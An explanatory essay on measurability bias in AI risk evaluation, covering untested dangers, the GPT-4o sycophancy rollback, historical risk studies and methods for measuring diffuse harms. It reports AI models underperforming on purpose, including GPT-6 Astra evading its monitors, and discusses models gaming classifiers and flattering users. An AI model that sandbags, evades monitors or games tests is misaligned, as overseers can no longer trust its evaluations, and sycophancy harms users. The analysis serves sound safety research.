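These networks are also cheap to use once they exist. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long run on an AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If every successful run on Zero Energy had cost the median amount for its model, all 23 together would have cost:

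12 × $168 + 11 × $429 = $6,735

This is little more than half of the biology trial's $12,400 per participant. The cyber figure leaves out the five months of building, but AISI can spread that cost over many models, which isn't possible for most of the cost of a laboratory trial. The difference in cost would explain why realistic tests have advanced faster in cyber, even if testers considered both dangers equally serious.

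Several untested steps depend on how other people respond. An employee may not believe an email, a security team may notice an intruder, and a supplier may refuse to sell a material. Testers can't safely rehearse the release of a pathogen, so leaving out that step is not a sign of bias. They could study the other steps, but doing so would cost more and produce less uniform results.

Of these, the security team would be the easiest to automate, since software can watch a network and respond to an intruder. Testing deceptive emails would still require human readers. If cyber ranges gain automated defenders long before anyone regularly tests whether staff fall for a model's emails, ease of scoring will be a likely reason, though testers might also have decided that defenders matter more.

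## What happens to a danger that has no score?

A danger that has no score tends to drop out of release decisions, even when the people deciding know about it. Developers usually commit to act based on test results, so a danger without a test doesn't require them to do anything. The safety report then covers only the dangers that have tests, and readers can easily misread good results on those tests as showing that the model is safe overall.

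### From no test to no duty

Suppose a developer's staff suspect that a new model makes people less inclined to check what it tells them. They have no test for this, so they cannot set a score at which the model would be too dangerous to release. The developer has promised safeguards for models that cross a threshold, but without a threshold those safeguards never take effect. OpenAI's Research Categories are in this position because they have no thresholds. When managers decide whether to release the model, they have test results for cyber attack and biology, but perhaps only one employee's concern about other dangers.

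The system card comes last and describes the tests the developer ran, so the suspected harm may not appear in it. A reader then cannot tell whether the staff tested for the harm and found little, judged it minor without testing, or never thought of it.

Developers can interrupt this sequence by setting a threshold, as Google DeepMind did for manipulation. Even without a finished test, somebody then has to ask before each release whether the model has reached the threshold.

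### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail how it released a model with a fault that it knew about in general but did not test for. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI had reported in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

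The fault came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score well. For this update OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new score and several other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

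Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
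| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Nothing about sycophancy, which had no test |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model. But none of this work had produced a release test, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy specifically. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

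OpenAI therefore had to weigh two sets of good numbers against a feeling. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

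The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because a second measure adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of, and the trial then measured whether people approved, so a more sycophantic model could do better on both.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was proxy measurements or qualitative signals and user trials looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. For dangers that have no score, the promise about qualitative signals matters more than the new tests, because it lets OpenAI stop a release over an expert's concern.

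The testers' unease is easy to overrate in hindsight. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings would then be right, and a company that cancelled an update after every warning would lose almost five sound updates for each faulty one it stopped. Testing for a few more days after each warning would do much less harm. In this case, testers could have spent those days checking whether the model agreed with people who were plainly wrong.

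The GPT-4o case is only indirect evidence about dangerous capability assessment, because sycophancy is a behaviour and the model did not become able to do anything newly dangerous. It is more direct evidence of how a company weighs scored and unscored evidence. The fault was also unusually easy to discover, because users noticed it within days. If a model slowly weakened people's habit of checking claims, the company would get no such quick signal, and users might rate the model highly throughout.

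### Tribe's soft variables

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe described a similar conflict between numbers and impressions in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He objected to a proposal by the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley to have experts show jurors how a statistic should change their estimate of a defendant's guilt. The experts would use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

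Their example was a woman stabbed to death after a quarrel with her boyfriend. The knife has a palm print like his, of a kind that one person in a thousand would leave. Suppose a juror thought, before hearing about the print, that there was a 25% chance that he had used the knife to kill her. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave such a print and that an innocent man's would match only by coincidence. The juror's new estimate would be:

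0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 0.997

Tribe pointed out that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that someone might have framed the boyfriend by planting a knife he had handled. If each of these possibilities has a 10% chance, the estimate becomes:

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × (0.001 + 0.1)) ≈ 0.75

The chance that he is innocent rises from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 4. The rarity of the print now hardly matters, because framing is a hundred times more likely than coincidence. Finkelstein and Fairley had a figure for coincidence but none for framing, and Tribe suspected they overlooked framing because it was awkward to fit into the formula.

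A jury that heard the figure 0.997 would find it hard to adjust for a vague possibility that the defendant had been framed. Tribe called this the dwarfing of soft variables, and summed up the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He concluded that putting numbers on only some of the factors could lead to more mistakes than putting numbers on none.

Tribe limited his argument to juries. A professional body with enough time and training might learn not to give the numbers too much weight. The staff who decide on an AI release are closer to such a body than to a jury, but so were Finkelstein and Fairley, and they still left out the chance of framing. Tribe also acknowledged that mathematics helped expose this error. Nobody knew the true chance of framing, but a rough guess of 10% was enough to show that it mattered more than the one figure everyone had.

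### Sabotage and the Reactor Safety Study

The first thorough estimate of the risk from American nuclear power stations left out a danger because nobody could give it a probability. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led the work for the US government from 1972, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study took 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a failed pump, and combined their probabilities. They estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. For 100 reactors, they estimated a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking a populated area.

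Many people had asked the team to include sabotage. The team replied in the study's limitations section that it could not cover the subject fully because "no convincing way could be found to estimate the probability" of such attacks.

Rasmussen's team addressed sabotage in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the study. The team judged that successful sabotage was unlikely under the security measures then in place, and it expected the worst attack to be no more severe than the worst accident it had already considered. It also noted that having no estimate for sabotage made protection against it more important.

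These judgements were in words, however, and the headline figures were sums. Leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. Imagine that the yearly chance of sabotage killing 1,000 or more people was 1 in 100,000 across all the reactors, which many would still call unlikely. The total would then be:

1 / 1,000,000 + 1 / 100,000 = 11 / 1,000,000

The risk of a disaster on that scale would be eleven times the published figure, even if the team was right about everything it wrote on sabotage.

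The caveat also failed to reach most readers. The study's short executive summary never mentions sabotage. One of its questions is how anyone can know that the study covered all accidents. The answer is that the team's systematic approach made it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. This is strictly correct, because sabotage is not an accident, but it would have misled a reader who wanted to know how dangerous the reactors were.

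The team calculated a number for fire, but not for sabotage, because a fire had happened and engineers could analyse it. The draft had considered large electrical fires only in words. After one broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the team calculated their contribution for the final version and found that it made no significant difference to the results.

Three years later, a group of outside experts reviewed the study for the commission. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that the executive summary, by far the most widely read part among the public and policymakers, described the study poorly. The group criticized the summary for understating the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates, not for omitting sabotage. They could not tell whether the probabilities were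 too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. They were also unconvinced that fires contributed as little as the team had calculated.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disavowed the summary. In January 1979 its secretary told staff to distribute the summary and the study only with the review and a new policy statement (Chilk, 1979, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*). In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a later case about the Limerick nuclear plant, a court held that the commission had not acted arbitrarily when it refused to consider the risk of sabotage. The ruling meant that a regulator could lawfully leave a recognised danger out of its decision.

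The study is also evidence that incomplete numbers can draw attention to neglected dangers. Lewis and colleagues considered its method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. The calculations had shown that small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the overall risk, and the reviewers criticised the commission for not changing its priorities in response. Where data were lacking, they recommended that analysts state the limits of knowledge and not be pressed to quantify beyond upper and lower bounds. Developers could follow the same advice by listing in a system card the dangers they considered but could not test.

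### What a passed test cannot promise

Even a danger that has a test can give false assurance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examined two assumptions behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that fails to show an ability in testing cannot cause harm with it. The other is that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. The researchers, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that tests of a model's behaviour could not justify either assumption. They identified four assurances that such tests could not give:

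- *An upper limit on what a model can do.* Better tools or further training may bring out an ability that testers missed. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.
- *A reliable forecast.* The expected warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or so shortly before it that the next round of tests comes too late.
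- *Proof that a model will not misuse its abilities.* A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Testers can set traps that tempt it to misbehave, but good behaviour in a trap does not show that it would behave well elsewhere.
- *Coverage of dangers that nobody has thought of.* Testers look only for abilities that they can imagine.

Barnett and Thiergart still thought tests were worth running. A successful attack in a test proves that a model has at least that ability, and testers who are better than real attackers at drawing out a model's abilities can, in principle, assess the risk of misuse. But they worried that policymakers would treat passed tests as a guarantee, and recommended that tests not be the main basis for decisions.

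Much of what Barnett and Thiergart feared in 2024 has since happened. Results on the Zero Energy network jumped abruptly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra proved able to underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. They also warned that a model could cause harm before its release, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers have also begun to use evidence other than capability scores, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its own training and testing. This evidence makes developers less likely to base a decision on one passed test alone, but it cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

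False assurance is now less of a problem in cyber, because the strongest models do so well on cyber tests that the results alarm people. It is more likely for dangers with weak tests or none. A developer that reports alarming cyber results and strong cyber safeguards will look candid and careful, and readers may assume it was as careful about other dangers.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in November 2025 that if leaders respond only to the problems they can see, solving those problems could make the others worse. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot.

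A clear test result is one of the easiest ways to make a danger legible, so measurability bias would tend to make some dangers much more legible than others. However, most people understand the danger of nuclear war without a score, and a score can be meaningless to the official who receives it.

The argument has three premises:

1. Leaders will not deploy a powerful AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem.
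2. They will deploy it despite serious problems that they cannot see.
3. The unseen problems take time to solve, and earlier deployment leaves less of it.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe and could make one more likely by removing the reason to wait. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first premise. In it, researchers solve a visible problem in year 4, or in year 2 with extra effort, and a hidden problem in year 5 either way. The table gives the number of years society uses the system with each problem unsolved.

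| What leaders do | Effort on the visible problem | Deployment | Years exposed to the visible problem | Years exposed to the hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the visible problem is solved | Normal | Year 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait until the visible problem is solved | Extra | Year 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Deploy regardless | Normal | Year 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deploy regardless | Extra | Year 1 | 1 | 4 |

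If leaders wait, the extra effort adds two years of exposure to the hidden problem without reducing any other exposure. If they deploy regardless, the extra effort removes two years of exposure to the visible problem and does no harm.

Several of Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". In a milder example, OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update even though it knew about the risk of sycophancy and had heard its testers' doubts. Other evidence supports Dai. OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and the government made a similar request to Anthropic. Leaders evidently do sometimes wait, but the delays have been short, and concern about cyber attack, the danger with the clearest scores, prompted at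 least the request to Anthropic.

The first premise is therefore partly true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Dai's. Work on visible problems may bring deployment forward somewhat, but it also protects people whenever leaders decide not to wait. Dai's argument applies much more to safeguards than to tests. A test that reveals a dangerous ability gives leaders a reason to wait, and only a reassuring result or an effective safeguard removes one. On this reasoning, another alarming cyber test would harm work on hidden dangers only by using up money and staff.

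Another reply is that people can make hidden problems visible. Dai agrees and considers this the most important work, so the reply challenges only the idea that safety researchers must either work on visible problems or worry helplessly about hidden ones. Research on how to measure manipulation or the loss of people's ability to check claims would count as such work. Dai warns that once a problem becomes visible, solving it can again speed up deployment while other problems remain hidden, so researchers should be ready to move on.

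Work on a visible problem can also prepare researchers for a hidden one. Dai attributes a version of this argument to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who held that learning to align current models builds skills needed to align much more capable ones. Similarly, experiments on persuasion in a single conversation might teach researchers how to study effects that build up over years. The argument is weaker for another capture-the-flag challenge, which would teach them very little about persuasion or its long-term effects.

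The two main replies are in tension. If leaders ignore the problems they can see, making a hidden problem visible will not persuade them to wait. Making it visible could still attract researchers and money, which would bring a solution sooner. A new test for a neglected danger would then be useful even if no developer delayed a release because of it, but much less useful than Dai hopes.

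## How can diffuse and ill-defined harms be assessed?

Researchers can assess diffuse harms by looking for warning signs in real conversations, following users for weeks, questioning experts whose accuracy they have checked, and monitoring models after release. None gives as clear a result as a capture-the-flag hacking test, and all work better for harm to individual users than for harm to a whole society.

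### From a broad idea to recorded cases

To operationalise a concept is to turn it into something that people can observe and record. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI researchers borrow a procedure from the social sciences, where scholars have measured disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. In outline, researchers:

1. gather the different meanings that people attach to the concept;
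2. choose an explicit definition and a list of indicators, which are observable signs of the concept;
3. build instruments to record the indicators, such as instructions for human graders or an automated classifier;
4. apply the instruments to a sample, and check that the results mean what they should.

Suppose researchers want to know how much an AI model demeans social groups. They might cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and choose indicators such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Graders count how often each indicator appears in a sample of the model's answers, and the researchers add up the counts. If a colleague then notices that the list leaves out common slurs, their definition of demeaning needs more work, however carefully the graders counted.

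Wallach and colleagues want to separate the debate about definitions from the work of building measurement instruments, so that people without technical training can take part in the debate. For example, someone with a disability can object to a definition of demeaning text without knowing how a classifier works.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) follows similar steps for a much vaguer concern, that AI assistants might weaken people's control over their own lives. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, define a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

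Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects, as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant that leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected has mild potential to distort beliefs. They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending an AI-written message and said "it wasn't me".

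Researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

| What the AI might distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
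| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

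These rates are rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of checks, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation mild would pass the same check for everything except the severe cases. Errors also matter more when the event is rare. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 3,000, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. Some mistakes were obvious, such as when a classifier meant to find users who treated the AI as their master also flagged users who made the AI call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

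Measurability bias can also affect how a harm is defined. Wallach and colleagues accept that researchers often revise a definition because the original would take too many resources to measure. Sharma and colleagues say they were interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they narrowed their definition to a form that was "tractable to investigate". That definition leaves out most of the slow loss of people's ability to check claims. For example, an assistant that is always accurate would be rated "none" for distorting beliefs, even if its users had stopped checking its answers months ago.

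The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New models came out at about that time and may explain the rise, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using records of ordinary use.

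### Following users over time

A randomised trial can separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial with 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine conditions combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

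On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and daily use ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28. Someone having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more because of it, so this result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness.

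The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, but their results are mixed. At average levels of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who wanted a single score for emotional harm would have to decide whether loneliness or dependence matters more.

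An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If a chatbot badly affected 1 person in 100, a trial with 981 participants would include about ten such people, or roughly one in each of its nine conditions.

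*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this design by randomly assigning how strongly the model tried to form a relationship with the user. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, controlled this "dose" with a steering vector, which is an adjustment to a model's internal activity. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

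In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher on a 100-point engagement scale than versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over the month, participants became sadder about the conversations ending, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

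A developer who measured only first impressions would have overrated the relationship-seeking versions. User ratings have misled developers before, as when OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Ratings may also fail to reveal disempowerment, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Four weeks is still short for a harm that builds up over years, so researchers have to extrapolate. Regulators of chemicals and radiation have faced the same problem for decades, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from them. Toxicologists often give animals high doses and then estimate what much lower doses do to people. They can assume that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose, or that doses below some threshold are harmless,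 and the choice can change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

A trial might find that using a chatbot for an hour a day causes 3% of users to lose confidence in their own judgement. If harm is proportional to use, six minutes a day would affect 0.3% of users, or 300,000 people out of 100 million, but it would affect nobody if anything under ten minutes is harmless. The trial could not show which assumption was right, because nobody in it used the chatbot for only six minutes a day.

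### Asking experts and checking their answers

Experts can estimate the size of a danger even where no test or trial exists. Several recent AI panels, including the one on malware, followed a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts give written reasons for their first estimates, then focus their discussion on the points where they disagree most. They do not have to reach agreement. According to Murray and colleagues, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

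*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that the full process takes highly skilled people weeks or months of part-time work. Neither this process nor the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used to rank AI risks shows which experts are right.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a way to check experts' judgements. Besides the questions they care about, the organisers ask calibration questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

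If an accurate expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside them. Through bad luck, that expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more only about 0.2%, so an expert with five misses is probably overconfident. Organisers also score how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could avoid misses by making every range enormous. They multiply this score by the accuracy score to weight each expert's answers, and give no weight to experts whose accuracy is too low.

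Credentials are a poor substitute for this check. In 33 studies from between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by their scores produced more accurate and more informative combined estimates than equal weighting did.

For diffuse AI harms, organisers could take calibration questions from trials that have ended but not yet been reported. For instance, before Kirk and colleagues released their results, experts could have estimated how the relationship-seeking versions' lead would change by the twentieth session. Because the lead shrank, an expert who had been sure it would grow would have less influence on the panel's estimates of long-term effects.

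But success on such questions may not carry over to slow social change. Colson and Cooke consider the method best for quantities that people could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They note that when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, nobody may have the expertise to predict it. The loss of people's ability to check claims is probably such an outcome, and someone who predicts month-long trials well might be no better than anyone else at predicting it.

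Expert panels can also favor harms that are easier to measure. Murray and colleagues built their questions on an existing cyber benchmark, which gave the experts something specific to discuss. A panel on people losing the ability to check claims would have no such benchmark to start from.

### Monitoring after release

Some harms appear only when large numbers of people use a model, so developers and researchers need to keep measuring after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evaluations before release as "now common", but says that best practices, validated methods and even a shared vocabulary for monitoring after release are only starting to develop. The report is based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with government staff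 and about 200 outside experts.

Monitoring requires an indicator, a record of its normal level, a rule for how large a change should trigger a review, and someone with authority to respond. Workshop participants reported that they were often unsure what to measure, lacked baselines, and did not know what to do once they found an anomaly. The open questions listed in NIST (2026) also include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

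Participants named the streetlight effect as a major challenge, and the NIST report contains a mild case of it. To keep the project manageable, Rao, Keller and colleagues covered measurements of AI systems and left out social indicators and broad economic trends. This limit was sensible for one report, but a decline in people's ability to check claims would show up mainly in social indicators.

Incident reporting collects cases of harm one by one. The public AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. A similar monitor run by the OECD draws on groups of news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that the count in such a database is probably a lower bound for most kinds of harm. Reported cases are also often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents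 from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, finds that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about an incident's cause and severity.

A diffuse harm may produce no incident to report. Rao, Keller and colleagues cite earlier researchers who asked how a database could record harm that affects thousands of people but is undetectable in any one of them.

Developers could look for such effects by running randomised trials inside their own products. For example, a developer could show sources prominently to one random group of users and less prominently to another, then compare how often each group opens the sources. A trial that needs 9,500 people per group to detect a two-point difference would be very large for a university but small for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It could also run for a year during normal use, provided users had agreed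 to take part.

The result would still be a count of clicks, which a developer could raise simply by making the links larger.

### When an indicator becomes a target

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that, under Goodhart's law, any indicator that companies compete to improve will eventually become unreliable. Its example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

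AI makes the problem of gamed tests worse, because a model trained on a test score can learn to game the test without any engineer planning the deception. Gasser and colleagues think stricter tests can reduce the problem but never remove it.

Suppose Anthropic trained its models to get low scores from the disempowerment classifier. A model might learn to stop confirming delusions. Or it might learn to drop the emphatic language that often appears in severe cases, such as "CONFIRMED", and endorse the same beliefs in calmer words. Either change could lower the measured rate, but only the first would make users safer.

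Gasser and colleagues want institutions to oversee the measurements as well as the models. Regulators, auditors or standards bodies would regularly review whether an indicator still tracks the harm, and would involve social scientists and affected communities. They would keep separate indicators for different aspects of a model's effects, because combining them into one score hides trade-offs. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. When an indicator fails, the institution would study why before replacing it. For example, a sudden run of near-perfect scores might mean that test questions had leaked into training data.

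The argument is strongest for scores that developers train on or advertise. Gasser and colleagues call decay inevitable, but the pressure that causes it varies a lot. A national survey of how well people check claims could stay useful for decades, because a single developer would have little influence over the result and little to gain from improving it.

Sunset clauses could also make slow harms harder to detect. Researchers need to measure the same thing for ten years to find a ten-year decline, and replacing the indicator every second year would break the series. Institutions could avoid this by continuing to measure an old indicator after it stops counting towards release decisions.

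Citing the NIST report, Gasser and colleagues also say that far more resources go to testing before release than to monitoring. This may well be true, but NIST's main finding is about how mature the methods are, which is weaker evidence about how organisations allocate resources.

### Is a rough number better than none?

Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, defended rough numbers in the debates over chemical safety. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* quotes him as writing that quantitative risk assessment "is not perfect, but it is better than nothing". The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was more sceptical, and thought the search for ever more refined numbers could become a permanent excuse to delay action on harms that people were already experiencing.

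Whether a rough number helps depends largely on the decision it informs. Suppose the true rate of severe potential to distort beliefs is somewhere between a third and three times the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues measured. With 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 25,000 to 230,000 cases daily. Even the lower figure would justify assigning a team to the problem. Without any number, the people deciding on a release might treat the danger as zero, as readers of the *Reactor Safety Study* could do with sabotage.

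The same estimate would be a poor basis for choosing between two models with rates of 0.076% and 0.060%, because the difference could easily come from the classifier making different errors on each model. A rough number can also do more harm than good if a company rewards staff for lowering it, or if readers mistake it for a measure of the whole danger. In those cases, it would be safer to say plainly that nobody has measured the harm.

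Nader's objection is strongest when the evidence already justifies an easy precaution. If several users report that a chatbot encouraged their delusions, a developer does not need to know the national rate before making the chatbot less agreeable. An estimate of the rate is more useful when the remedy is expensive or has serious drawbacks.

American regulators learned that the people who produce an estimate can shape it to fit a decision. By the early 1980s, federal agencies were reaching very different estimates of chemical risks from the same studies because they made different assumptions. In 1983, a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended clearly separating *risk assessment* (judging how large a harm is and how certain the evidence is) from *risk management* (deciding what to do about it). This made it easier to tell whether people disagreed about the science or about how much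 risk to accept, though it did not end the disputes.

### Practical rules

The evidence supports several rules for organisations that test AI models:

1. List the untested dangers in every safety report, and put the list in the summary. The report should state whether testers judged each danger to be minor, had no method for testing it or ran out of time.

2. Reserve part of the testing budget for building new tests. Otherwise, frequent releases will tend to direct the money towards tests that already exist. Nobody has established the right share, but the work should go to people whose employer does not judge them by how many tests they complete.

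3. Start from the harm, and then decide whether testing a model is the right way to study it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers recommend mapping all the people, organisations and technology that contribute to a harm. They point out that after Hurricane Katrina the response included a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. For the loss of people's ability to check claims, such a map would include schools and newsrooms, and developers would need help from people who understand them.

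4. Write down what a definition leaves out and why. Sharma and colleagues did this when they limited their study to single conversations, so readers can see that a low rate does not rule out slower harm.

5. Use more than one kind of evidence, and keep at least one indicator out of training. If the disempowerment classifier's scores improve but users in a long trial do not fare any better, the classifier has probably stopped tracking the harm.

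6. Continue long studies even after a newer model has replaced the one they examine. Fang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, but their finding that the effects of voice and text depend on how much people use them gives researchers a specific question to ask about later models.

7. Let different people estimate a danger and decide whether to accept it. Before the results arrive, the decision-makers should write down what would make them delay a release or change the product, including evidence that has no score, such as repeated warnings from expert testers.
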